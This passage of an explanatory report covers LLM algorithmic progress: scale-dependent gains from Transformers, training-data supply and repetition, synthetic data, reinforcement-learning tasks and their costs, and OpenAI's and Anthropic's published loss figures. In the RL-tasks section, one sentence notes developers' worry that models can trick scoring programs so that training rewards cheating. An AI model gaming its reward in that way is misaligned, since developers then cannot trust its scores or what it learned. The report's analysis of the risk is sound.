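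Their formula gives a gain of 1.2-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP, 3.7-fold at 1.3 × 10²² and about 14-fold at 5.9 × 10²³, Chinchilla's training budget. Under Kaplan's rule, that budget would have gone to a model with roughly 810 billion parameters, trained on only 120 billion tokens.

Developers may never have followed the rule that closely. For GPT-3's compute budget, the rule gives about 520 billion parameters, but OpenAI used 175 billion. By the same formula, GPT-3's split between parameters and data used about 3 times as much compute as necessary, while the rule's split would have used 11 times as much. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know which recipe many developers used, so the historical gain was probably smaller than the calculated one.

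### Rebuilding the 22,000-fold saving

Gundlach and colleagues extended both curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023. At that scale, switching from LSTMs to Transformers trained by Kaplan's rule reduces the compute needed by a factor of 352, the better split by 3.7 and everything else by 2.6, for a combined factor of about 3,360. Because the factors multiply, it is natural to compare their contributions using logarithms. On that basis, the first two changes, whose savings depend on scale, account for 88% of the total.

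The 88% is a share of the gain they could reconstruct, which is still 6.5 times smaller than Ho and colleagues' figure. Better data, better tokenisation or many small innovations could explain the gap, as could an error in the fitted slopes. Replies to an earlier version of the paper quote a total gain above 20,000-fold, partly because that version extrapolated to the larger budgets of 2025. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* pointed out that the near-perfect match between that total and Ho and colleagues' older estimate was suspicious, since the calculation omitted several innovations that must have contributed something.

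### Why the rate of progress depends on the reference model

Suppose an old and a new method both give a loss 3.0 above the floor at 10¹⁶ FLOP. As compute (C) grows, the loss above the floor falls in proportion to C^−0.06 with the old method and C^−0.09 with the new one. These exponents are round numbers close to the slopes for LSTMs and Transformers. The table shows what happens as a developer scales up the new method without changing it.

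| Compute used with the new method (FLOP) | Loss above the floor | Compute the old method would need (FLOP) | Gain over the old method | Gain over the new method at its introduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | 4.5 | 10¹³ | 0.1 | 1 |
| 10¹⁶ | 3.0 | 10¹⁶ | 1 | 1 |
| 10¹⁸ | 2.0 | 10¹⁹ | 10 | 1 |
| 10²⁰ | 1.3 | 10²² | 100 | 1 |
| 10²² | 0.9 | 10²⁵ | 1,000 | 1 |

Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that training compute for notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year. At that pace, even with no further improvements after the new method appeared, efficiency would double every year when measured against the old method but stay the same when measured against the new one. Both measurements are correct, but only the second shows whether researchers are still finding better methods.

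In their version of this example, Gundlach and colleagues follow a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts Transformers. The models' efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but does not grow relative to ordinary Transformers. A steady yearly gain over a 2012 baseline is therefore weak evidence that today's methods will keep improving at the same rate.

In the first row of the table, at 10¹⁴ FLOP, the new method needs ten times the compute of the old one, so a laboratory that tested it only at that scale would probably drop it. Large budgets therefore help developers find scale-dependent methods as well as use them. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* adds that finding them takes less skill at large scale, since even a badly built Transformer would now beat an LSTM by a wide margin.

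### What small developers gain

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, for a developer training with 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of better methods may have cut compute needs only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement they expect from Moore's law over ten years. For developers at the frontier, they estimate a gain of tens of thousands of times.

The contrast is less stark when measured in loss. On the fitted curves, the Transformer's loss is about 0.6 below the LSTM's at equal compute, both at 10¹⁶ FLOP and at 10²² FLOP. The compute-equivalent gain is much bigger at 10²² FLOP because LSTMs improve very slowly there, so matching the Transformer would take more than a thousand times the compute. Small and large developers therefore got similar reductions in loss from the switch, but large developers could hardly have achieved theirs by training LSTMs with more compute.

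Every serious developer, large or small, now uses Transformers, so this history doesn't settle who will benefit from the next innovation. Even if gains depend on scale, small developers won't necessarily fall ever further behind. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) models developers with modest budgets and finds that they catch up in the long run. This result also holds for methods that change the slope, as long as some progress continues to reach the whole field.

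### How far the experiments can be stretched

The final experiments took three days on eight V100 chips, which Nvidia introduced in 2017. Epoch AI accepts that scale-dependence probably explains some of the measured progress, but objects to the extrapolation. The LSTM runs stopped at around 10¹⁷ FLOP, so a claim about 10²² FLOP extrapolates across five orders of magnitude, and the slopes might change over that range.

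Small errors in the slopes also greatly change the estimated total gain. Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by 25%, a change of less than 0.007. When they held the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain throughout, which makes that conclusion more robust than the 3,360-fold figure.

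The LSTM baseline is another weak point. It had a single layer and grew only in width, while the Transformers also grew in depth. Gundlach and colleagues tested two-layer LSTMs and found them worse at every size, but they found little earlier work on how to scale LSTMs, and better settings could narrow the gap. Training also adjusted the LSTM using dependencies of at most 32 tokens, which may have held it back. However, the passages were only 128 tokens long, which may have put the Transformers at a disadvantage, because much of their strength lies in using long passages.

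*Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that inherited baselines are often poorly tuned, and that careful tuning can almost eliminate the differences between designs, even in models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. The advantages of some designs may appear only at larger scales, or they may not exist at all.

Independent results support the direction of the LSTM finding. Kaplan and colleagues had already found that Transformers improve faster with size than LSTMs, and Droppo and Elibol found the same for speech in 2021. But improvements can fade with scale. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations that look good in small runs are disappointing in large ones.

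### Tests of other methods

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues proposed a similar distinction between compute-dependent and compute-independent innovations in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), before Gundlach and colleagues' experiments. They estimated from published results that the Transformer gave gains of 20- to 50-fold and mixtures of experts 7- to 11-fold, and they classed both as compute-dependent. The compute-independent innovations they reviewed each gave gains of less than 2-fold.

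They also trained models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Two of the methods they tested change attention, the part of a Transformer that relates each token to earlier ones. Sparse attention relates each token to only some of the earlier ones, and multi-query attention shares part of the calculation to save memory.

| Method | Expected type | Gain, 50 million parameters | Gain, 110 million parameters |
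|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both, with a faster implementation of attention | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |

These results only weakly support Sanderson and colleagues' framework, though the researchers read them as support. The supposedly independent methods lost much of their advantage when the model roughly doubled in size, and the dependent ones at best broke even. The sparse attention figures are also inconsistent. In the larger model, sparse attention reached a lower loss than the baseline, which by the study's definition should mean a gain of at least 1, but the reported gain is lower.

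Their policy conclusion, that limits on hardware would not stop all progress, relies partly on DeepSeek V3. DeepSeek trained that model with 2.8 million chip-hours, against 30.8 million for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which performed no better. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* uses the same comparison and adds that DeepSeek's most valuable innovations work best at scale. A developer with 2.8 million chip-hours is short of compute only in comparison with the largest companies, so the example is weak evidence about small developers.

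Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*. They worked at much larger scales and tuned each design separately. Their most successful variant starts training with fewer layers and gains more partway through. It needed 1.55 times less compute than a standard Transformer at 10²⁰ FLOP and 1.8 times less at 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP. The second result came from a run with eight times the compute of any used to fit the curve, and its loss matched the curve's prediction.

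Researchers can therefore still find innovations that change the slope of the scaling curve, but the effect is much weaker than the one Gundlach and colleagues measured. Chen and colleagues project a 2.7-fold saving at 10²⁵ FLOP, which means the advantage grows by about 11% for each tenfold increase in compute, whereas the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew 2.4-fold. A small developer could also get much of the benefit. Chen and colleagues note that most known improvements shift the curve without changing its slope.

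Mixtures of experts may matter more for the competition between developers. Gundlach and colleagues counted them as a constant 2-fold saving, but Forethought cites two studies in which the saving grows with compute. The saving is 7-fold at 10²² FLOP in one study and 20-fold at only 10²⁰ in the other, so the estimates differ widely. If either is right, the 88% share is too low. These models also favour large developers because, as Sanderson and colleagues describe, the hardware must hold all of the parameters, including those a given token doesn't use, and move data quickly between many chips.

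### Data and post-training

Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data and left it out of their 3,360-fold total because the published estimates were too uncertain. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) compared changes in model design between GPT-2 and OLMo 2, a recent open model, with changes in open training data from 2019 to 2025. They say a naive reading of their result implies that better data produced most of the progress in pretraining from 2019 to 2024.

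Better data may also be the largest source of gains for small developers. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and the open project nanochat now matches its performance for $73. The post attributes roughly 6-fold of this 600-fold fall to cheaper hardware, 8-fold to better data and the rest to better methods and software. That split is a guess by a self-described non-expert, but it suggests large gains at a scale individuals can afford. Some data improvements may favour small runs. Forethought cites a study in which filtering the training text helped at low compute but did harm at high compute.

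Post-training could still favour large developers. Reinforcement learning needs some successful attempts to reward, and a weak model may produce almost none. Forethought also cites studies in which small models stop improving at a much lower level than large ones. Gundlach and colleagues measured the compute-equivalent gain at different scales for pretraining, but no one has yet done this for reinforcement learning.

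Scale-dependence may also partly reflect what researchers chose to look for. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past progress favoured large runs but suggests that this was because developers expected their budgets to keep growing, and so had much more reason to look for methods that help most at scale than for ways to get the most from a small, fixed budget.

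## Is training data running short?

Developers who want to use more compute in pretraining also need more text. In Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, a model trained on D tokens cannot reach a loss below E + B/D^β, however many parameters it has. With the original constants, this limit is 1.85 for Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens. An infinitely large model trained on that text would do only slightly better than a balanced run with ten times Chinchilla's compute, which reaches 1.86. With the corrected constants, the infinitely large model would do about as well as a balanced run with a hundred times Chinchilla's compute.

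The rule C = 6ND relates training compute (C) to the number of parameters (N) and tokens (D). At 20 tokens per parameter, it gives D = √(20C/6), so a run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 18 trillion tokens and one of 10²⁷ FLOP needs about 58 trillion. The text needed grows with the square root of compute, so a run a hundred times larger needs ten times the text. Many developers use more text than this because they train smaller models on more tokens to make them cheaper to run.

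| Training compute (FLOP) | 20 tokens per parameter | 100 tokens per parameter | 2,000 tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 18 trillion | 41 trillion | 183 trillion |
| 10²⁷ | 58 trillion | 129 trillion | 577 trillion |
| 10²⁸ | 183 trillion | 408 trillion | 1,826 trillion |

### How much text there is

The best-known estimate of the supply comes from Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?* They started from the size of Google's index, about 250 billion web pages. An average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, at about four bytes per token. After allowing for uncertainty in each number, they estimated that the indexed web holds 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval of 130 to 2,100 trillion. Common Crawl, the free archive behind most open training sets, holds about 130 trillion. The whole web, including closed platforms and private messages,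 holds perhaps 3,100 trillion.

Much of this text is too low in quality to be useful. Villalobos and colleagues judged that developers could train on 10% to 40% of it without losing much performance, and that repeating this better text would increase its effective size three- to fivefold. These adjustments leave an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens. The largest known training sets had 10 to 15 trillion tokens in 2024, and dataset sizes had been growing 2.4-fold a year. On that trend, a single training run would use the whole stock in 2028, with a range of 2026 to 2032, and would require about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. If developers used 100 tokens per parameter instead of 20, a run would use the whole stock about a year earlier.

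The range is wide mainly because nobody knows the size of the web very well. The interval for the indexed web spans a factor of 16, which translates into a factor of about 260 in the compute of a balanced run. That is four years of growth in compute at the recent rate of about fourfold a year.

### The forecast in 2026

In 2022, the same researchers warned that high-quality text could run out by 2026. Fortune (2024) reported that they had since predicted a later date, partly because developers had learned to train on the same sources several times.

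No evidence so far clearly contradicts the revised forecast. Its growth trend implies training sets of roughly 58 trillion tokens in 2026, about a fifth of the effective stock. However, the leading developers rarely publish the size of their training sets, and some may be much closer to the limit. Patel and Han say that frontier models use up to 100 times as many tokens per parameter as the balanced ratio. At the top of that range, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need 577 trillion tokens, nearly twice the effective stock.

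Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that limited data already somewhat reduces the gains from larger pretraining runs, but that AI progress kept up its pace in 2025 because new techniques such as reinforcement learning made up for the shortage. This is an informed opinion rather than a measurement, but it fits Villalobos and colleagues' expectation that developers would probably find ways around the limit. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) lists medical and mathematical text, good code and languages other than English as especially scarce kinds of data.

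### Repeating the same text

The simplest way around the limit is to train on the same text more than once. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) ran controlled experiments with limited text and adapted Hoffmann and colleagues' formula to discount repeated tokens. Training for up to about four epochs (passes through the text) worked nearly as well as training on the same amount of fresh text, with diminishing returns after that. They also found that adding computer code could further double the supply.

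Training on the same text four times allows a balanced run to use 16 times the compute, which is about two years of growth at the recent rate. But the estimate of 300 trillion tokens already includes repetition, so repeating text does not postpone the forecast date.

In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) measured the value of repetition more directly. They trained models with 23 million to 361 million parameters for 1 to 16 epochs and compared each one with models of the same size trained on fresh text. If two epochs of a billion tokens work as well as 1.9 billion fresh tokens, for example, each repeated token is worth 0.9 of a fresh one. In their experiments, each token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of fresh ones after four or five epochs at up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about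 ten epochs at 300 tokens per parameter.

Repeating training data too many times can make a model worse. With 500 million unique tokens, Chai and Xiong's fitted curve reaches its lowest loss at 164 million parameters and 5.3 epochs, and any compute beyond that raises the loss. Muennighoff and colleagues' formula can't show this because it never gives repeated tokens a negative value. In about a quarter of the repeated runs that Chai and Xiong could check, the model ended up worse than after a single epoch. Larger models tolerated less repetition of a fixed body of text, with the best number of epochs falling from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion.

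Chai and Xiong kept the training recipe fixed, but a different recipe can get much more from the same text. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how well a model could do with only 200 million tokens of web text and no limit on compute. With standard settings, the models overfitted, meaning they learned their training text too closely and predicted new text less well. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

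The main remedy was much stronger weight decay, a penalty that keeps parameters small. The best setting for the largest models was about 30 times the usual one. Loss then fell steadily as models grew, towards an estimated limit of 3.43 for an infinitely large model. Kim and colleagues reduced loss further by training several models separately and averaging their predictions. Together, three models of 300 million parameters beat the estimated limit for a single model of any size. They estimate that the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much data to match the best loss achievable with both changes.

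Averaging the outputs of many models takes a lot of compute for every answer, but the researchers distilled a group of eight into a single model and kept 83% of the benefit. In a test on mathematical text, their method did better with 4 billion tokens than ordinary training did with the full 73 billion.

These savings require a great deal of compute. The largest model had 140 times as many parameters per token as Chinchilla's ratio recommends. The method therefore needs less data but more chips, which favors the companies that have them. It is also unproven at large scale, since a balanced run of 10²⁶ FLOP uses about 90,000 times as much text as the main experiments did.

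### Model-written text, images and private data

Language models can produce text in almost any quantity. In 2024, OpenAI's models reportedly generated 100 billion words a day, or 36.5 trillion a year. By comparison, Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people paid to type for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

Models trained repeatedly on synthetic (model-written) text can lose the variety of human writing, although mixing in human text reduces the problem. Forethought reports that purely synthetic data often does worse than a mixture that includes some human text. Synthetic data works best where a program can check the answers. AlphaGeometry, for example, learned to solve geometry problems entirely from synthetic data.

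Developers can also have a model rewrite existing web pages in a clearer or more instructive form. According to *Spend 80% of Your LLM Compute on Data, Not Training*, the BeyondWeb project reported 7.7 times faster training from systematic rephrasing. That saves a lot of compute, but it doesn't show that a very large run could reach a lower loss on the rewritten text than on the original. Patel and Han did not test synthetic data, and they call its effectiveness a crucial open question.

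Villalobos and colleagues estimated that the images on the web are equivalent to 300 trillion text tokens and the video to 1,350 trillion, and concluded that this was not enough to prevent a data shortage. Scientific records such as genome sequences are far more plentiful, but it is unclear how much they would improve a language model.

Social media platforms and messaging services each hold about a quadrillion tokens of text. Using all of it would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half and would violate users' privacy. The text is also spread among rival companies and is probably lower in quality than ordinary web pages.

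### Tasks in place of text

Reinforcement learning needs tasks instead of text. The model attempts each task in an environment, such as a copy of a code repository or an imitation of a spreadsheet program, and so generates its own training material. *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, by Mechanize, a company that builds such tasks, reports that attempts at demanding tasks average around 100,000 tokens. At that length, 64 attempts at one task produce 6.4 million tokens.

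Good tasks are scarce too. Barber and Denain gathered the views of 18 people at environment start-ups and AI developers for an article that Epoch AI published in January 2026. Their interviewees worried most about scoring programs that a model can trick, because training then rewards cheating. Tasks also have to be the right difficulty, because a model learns nothing from a task it always or never solves. Several interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2–3%. Finding experts was fairly easy, but it was hard to check their work as the number of tasks grew.

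Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000. A simple copy of a website costs around $20,000, and one interviewee estimated that a good imitation of a complex product such as Slack costs around $300,000. Mechanize estimates that developers spend about $2,400 on compute for each task, so buying cheaper tasks may waste more money than it saves. Mechanize sells expensive tasks, so it has an interest in that conclusion.

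Developers may also need tasks for many skills. Forethought notes that what models learn through reinforcement learning still seems to transfer poorly to other kinds of work. There is plenty of code to build tasks from, for instance, but far less material that demonstrates good judgement in research.

### Better data as a saving in compute

To measure how far better data reduces the compute needed for training, Patel and Han paired open training recipes with open text collections, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. They trained small models on the combinations, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text cut the compute needed 12-fold, while switching recipes cut it 3.7-fold.

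OpenWebText, a 2019 collection of web text, contained about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. UltraFineWeb, from 2025, draws on far more of the web and uses a trained classifier to select the pages most likely to improve a model.

The two gains overlap. Patel and Han's yearly rate for both changes together implies a saving of about 15-fold over the six years, whereas multiplying the separate gains would give 44-fold. The Shapley method, which averages over the two orders in which the changes can be made, attributes about 70% of the combined gain to data, measured on a logarithmic scale.

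*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from experience in the field. It lists reinforcement learning on checkable tasks as one of the few new methods with a large effect, and notes that even this depends on good data. Some individual results also suggest large gains from better data. *Spend 80% of Your LLM Compute on Data, Not Training* says that filtering for educational pages made the tokens in the FineWeb-Edu collection about eight times as effective. It also says that the open model OLMo 3 matched Alibaba's Qwen-3 32B with about a sixth of the training tokens, though the two models differ in more than their data.

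Other evidence points to a smaller role for data. Gundlach and colleagues cite a large comparison in which most older web collections were within threefold of one another in efficiency, at budgets of 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP. The researchers who ran it claimed a tenfold gain for their own new collection. Those budgets are 10 to 1,000 times larger than Patel and Han's largest. Patel and Han also expect data quality to matter less for large models, which have capacity to spare for mediocre text. They argue that better model designs have been valuable mainly because they made very large runs possible, which a comparison of small models can't show.

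The result also depends on the test. In Patel and Han's experiments, models trained on the Pile, a varied collection that includes scientific papers, patents and court opinions, did worse than those trained on the older OpenWebText. They suggest that their benchmarks mostly test knowledge of ordinary English prose. Better data may likewise explain much of the improvement in exam scores but less of Ho and colleagues' 22,000-fold saving, which they estimated from perplexity.

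Filtering also makes the shortage of text worse. A developer who keeps only the best tenth of Common Crawl has 13 trillion tokens. A balanced run of 10²⁷ FLOP would go through them more than four times, near the point where Chai and Xiong found that repeated tokens lose half their value. A run of 10²⁸ FLOP would go through them 14 times. Forethought points out that filtering can only raise average quality towards the best that people have already written, and that going beyond that means creating better data from scratch.

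### Who can afford the data?

Spending on data is growing quickly but is still small next to spending on compute. OpenAI expected to spend $500 million on training data in 2026, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report*. It projected spending about $19 billion on compute for research and development that year, so data would cost less than 3% as much. If the data figure includes licences from publishers, those must also be a minor expense.

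In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026), Anthropic's compute and infrastructure, including what it needs to serve customers, cost $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026.

A smaller company could afford a useful number of tasks, since 10,000 tasks at $1,000 each cost $10 million. Barber and Denain found that exclusive rights cost four to five times as much, so keeping the same 10,000 tasks from rivals would cost $40 million to $50 million. Rich developers can pay that more easily than smaller companies can, but it is still far less than they spend on chips.

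Data suppliers also sell to competing developers, which limits the advantage any one developer can buy. Mercor, one of the largest suppliers, recruits lawyers, doctors and other professionals to write tasks and judge answers. *The AI "data factory" behind OpenAI and Anthropic* (Qiezi, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information, reports that Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million, about 91% of it from companies that build general-purpose models. Its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and newer companies such as Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab. In November 2026, Mercor's chief executive announced new funding at a valuation of $20 billion and said developers of open models were adopting its services too (Foody, 2026, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*). The company hopes to win Chinese model developers as customers,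 according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

Some sources of training data are becoming less open. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that Scale AI, which earned more than $1.4 billion in 2024 from work for many developers, has since become mostly part of Meta. One founder told Barber and Denain that developers were also building substantially more RL environments themselves, which keeps their training priorities secret and avoids paying suppliers' profit margins.

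Usage data are harder to buy than tasks. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, can turn records of its users' work into training tasks. Companies without such a product can form partnerships, as Anthropic has with the biology software company Benchling and OpenAI has with Shopify and Stripe. Owners of valuable data or services can also refuse access. Amazon, for example, has blocked most AI agents from its site. It is unclear how much a model gains from usage data, but the advantage goes to companies with many users, whether or not they own the most chips.

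Knowing which training environments to build may matter more than owning the data. *Rethinking the Data Moat*, from the investment newsletter MBI Deep Dives, reports the view that environments improved over the past two years mostly because developers learned which ones were useful. If so, a rival could catch up by learning the same lessons, without buying or copying the original tasks.

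## Did recent gains come from pretraining or from later training?

Most of the estimates so far concern pretraining, but since 2024 developers have put much more compute into reinforcement learning and into letting finished models reason at length. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published figures that help separate these stages. They suggest that OpenAI's gains between GPT-4 in 2023 and the end of 2025 came mostly from later training, and that its pretraining then began to improve quickly again. The evidence for the first conclusion is fairly good, but the second relies on a private test set, and broader capability scores did not start rising faster at the same time.

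### How reinforcement learning turns compute into capability

Given a programming problem with automatic tests, the model writes several attempts, choosing its tokens partly at random so that the attempts differ. A program runs the tests and gives each attempt a score, such as 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. In GRPO, a widely used method, the training program then subtracts the attempts' average score from each score. It adjusts the model's parameters so that the tokens in above-average attempts become more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely. The process then repeats on the next problem with the slightly changed model.

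If two of eight attempts pass, the average score is 0.25. Each successful attempt counts for +0.75 and each failed one for −0.25. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every attempt counts for zero, and the compute used on them does not improve the model.

A model therefore needs some ability before this kind of training can work. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has a 73% chance of at least one success in 64 attempts. If it solves the problem 0.1% of the time, the chance is only 6%. Better pretraining makes successes more common, so it also reduces the compute that reinforcement learning needs.

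Most of the compute goes into generating the attempts and training on them. A model with N active parameters uses about 2N FLOP to generate a token and 6N to train on it, or 8N in total. For a model like DeepSeek V3, which has 37 billion active parameters, 64 attempts of 100,000 tokens each would take about 1.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. About two million such groups of attempts would take 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is Epoch AI's estimate for the later version of DeepSeek V3.

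Each group contains 6.4 million tokens but yields only 64 passes or failures. In pretraining, the same number of tokens would give the model 6.4 million predictions to learn from. Reinforcement learning thus provides far less information per operation, but that information shows whether a whole piece of work succeeded, which ordinary text rarely does.

### Returns that level off

Pretraining had scaling laws by 2020, but developers had no comparable way to predict the results of reinforcement learning. Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one chip) to look for one. They compared common design choices and fitted an S-curve to the results. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey that has since grown to include their work, gives the formula as

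score = r₀ + (A − r₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

where C is the compute used for reinforcement learning and r₀ is the score at the start. A is the ceiling that the score approaches, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the score rises around that point.

The formula separates changes that get the model to its ceiling sooner from changes that raise the ceiling, which are easy to confuse in a short experiment. In the table's invented example, both recipes start at 20% and have B = 1. Recipe 1 has a ceiling of 70% and gets halfway there after 10,000 GPU-hours. Recipe 2 has a ceiling of 80% but needs 30,000 GPU-hours to get halfway.

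| GPU-hours of reinforcement learning | Recipe 1 | Recipe 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 24.5% | 21.9% |
| 10,000 | 45.0% | 35.0% |
| 100,000 | 65.5% | 66.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 69.5% | 78.3% |

A laboratory with only 10,000 GPU-hours would choose the first recipe, while one with a million would choose the second. According to the survey, real choices involve the same trade-off: letting the model write longer attempts, or using more attempts for each adjustment, slows early gains but raises the ceiling. Small experiments can therefore lead a developer to reject the method that works best at scale, as they can with new model designs.

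Returns also fall off more sharply than in pretraining. In the table, once recipe 1 has passed its halfway point, the next tenfold increase in compute adds 20 percentage points, and the one after that adds only 4. In Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, each tenfold increase removes about 29% of the remaining reducible loss, so progress is slow but never levels off so clearly. A developer at the top of the S-curve has to raise the ceiling with a better model, recipe or set of tasks.

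A larger model seems to be the most effective of these. Khatri and colleagues trained an ordinary model with 8 billion parameters and a mixture of experts that uses 17 billion parameters per token. According to the survey, the larger model matched the smaller one with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute and then surpassed it. This shows that gains from the two stages are not independent, because reinforcement learning achieves more with a better starting model. The comparison leaves out the extra cost of pretraining the larger model, so it doesn't establish which stage is the better use of money.

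The longest run, on the smaller model, used 100,000 GPU-hours and closely followed the curve that Khatri and colleagues had extrapolated from its earlier part. Scores on AIME, a mathematics competition outside the training data, also rose steadily. The close fit is good evidence that the curve can predict a single run. It is weaker evidence about frontier developers, because DeepSeek V3 took 28 times as many chip-hours to train and a leading developer trains on many kinds of task, each of which might have its own ceiling.

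Later training also has no settled equivalent of pretraining's rule of 20 tokens per parameter. With a fixed compute budget, a developer can generate more attempts at each problem, include more problems or train for more steps. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) covers part of this choice, namely how best to use the compute for generating attempts.

### Paying for longer reasoning

A finished model can also use more compute to answer a question. By writing out intermediate steps, it can break a hard problem into easier ones, detect a mistake and try another approach. For the model with 37 billion parameters in use, an answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 7 × 10¹³ FLOP and one of 100,000 tokens takes about 7 × 10¹⁵. These figures exclude the extra compute needed to relate each token to a long passage. Generating about 500 million of the longer answers would use as much compute as training the model.

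Another way to use the compute is to generate many separate answers and choose among them. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time and its attempts are independent, ten attempts will include a correct answer 40% of the time, and a hundred will do so more than 99% of the time. To benefit fully, the user needs a reliable way to recognise the correct answer, such as a proof checker or a set of software tests. Without one, the user can take the most common answer, but this fails on problems where a particular mistake is more common than the correct answer.

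Longer reasoning can replace some training compute, but not all of it. Snell and colleagues tested this trade-off in their 2024 paper, *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*. On problems that a small model sometimes solved, giving it more compute when answering let it beat a model 14 times larger at equal total compute. On the hardest problems, using the extra compute for pretraining worked better.

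Reinforcement learning usually comes with longer reasoning. Training on checkable tasks rewards whatever leads to a correct result, which for difficult tasks is often longer and more careful work. A score measured while the model reasons at length therefore reflects both the training and the extra inference compute.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic published

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published pretraining results for the company's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The figures are log-perplexities (another name for loss) on a fixed set of OpenAI's internal code that the company keeps out of training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A recent model that produced what Pachocki calls groundbreaking results in mathematics scored about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from about 2.7 for GPT-3.5 to 2.1 for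 the recent model.

Pachocki thinks pretraining creates a model's abilities, most of them latent, and later stages draw them out. GPT-4, for example, already reasoned well in writing, and OpenAI then developed this ability to create its reasoning models. He proposed perplexity as a shared measure of progress and a basis for agreed limits on development.

Anthropic replied on 4 December. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 paper on scaling laws, published the company's losses since Claude 1 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool but points out that it does not depend on reinforcement learning. In *Anthropic makes a rare disclosure of its loss curves* (2026), the Chinese technology outlet Jiqizhixin reported the numbers from his charts, including scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch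 Capabilities Index.

| Model | Developer | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | OpenAI | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | OpenAI | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 140.5 |
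| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model, November 2026 | Anthropic | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Kaplan warns that only the shapes of the two companies' loss curves are comparable, because each company uses its own data and units (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). The AECI scores are not quite comparable either, because Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in the publicly available one.

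### Equal pretraining, unequal models

The clearest evidence that later training produced recent gains comes from models with almost the same loss. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 differ in loss by only 0.002, but their AECI scores rise from 127 to 149. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet have the same loss to three decimal places, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 10.5 points higher. Pretraining, at least as these tests measure it, can hardly explain these gains.

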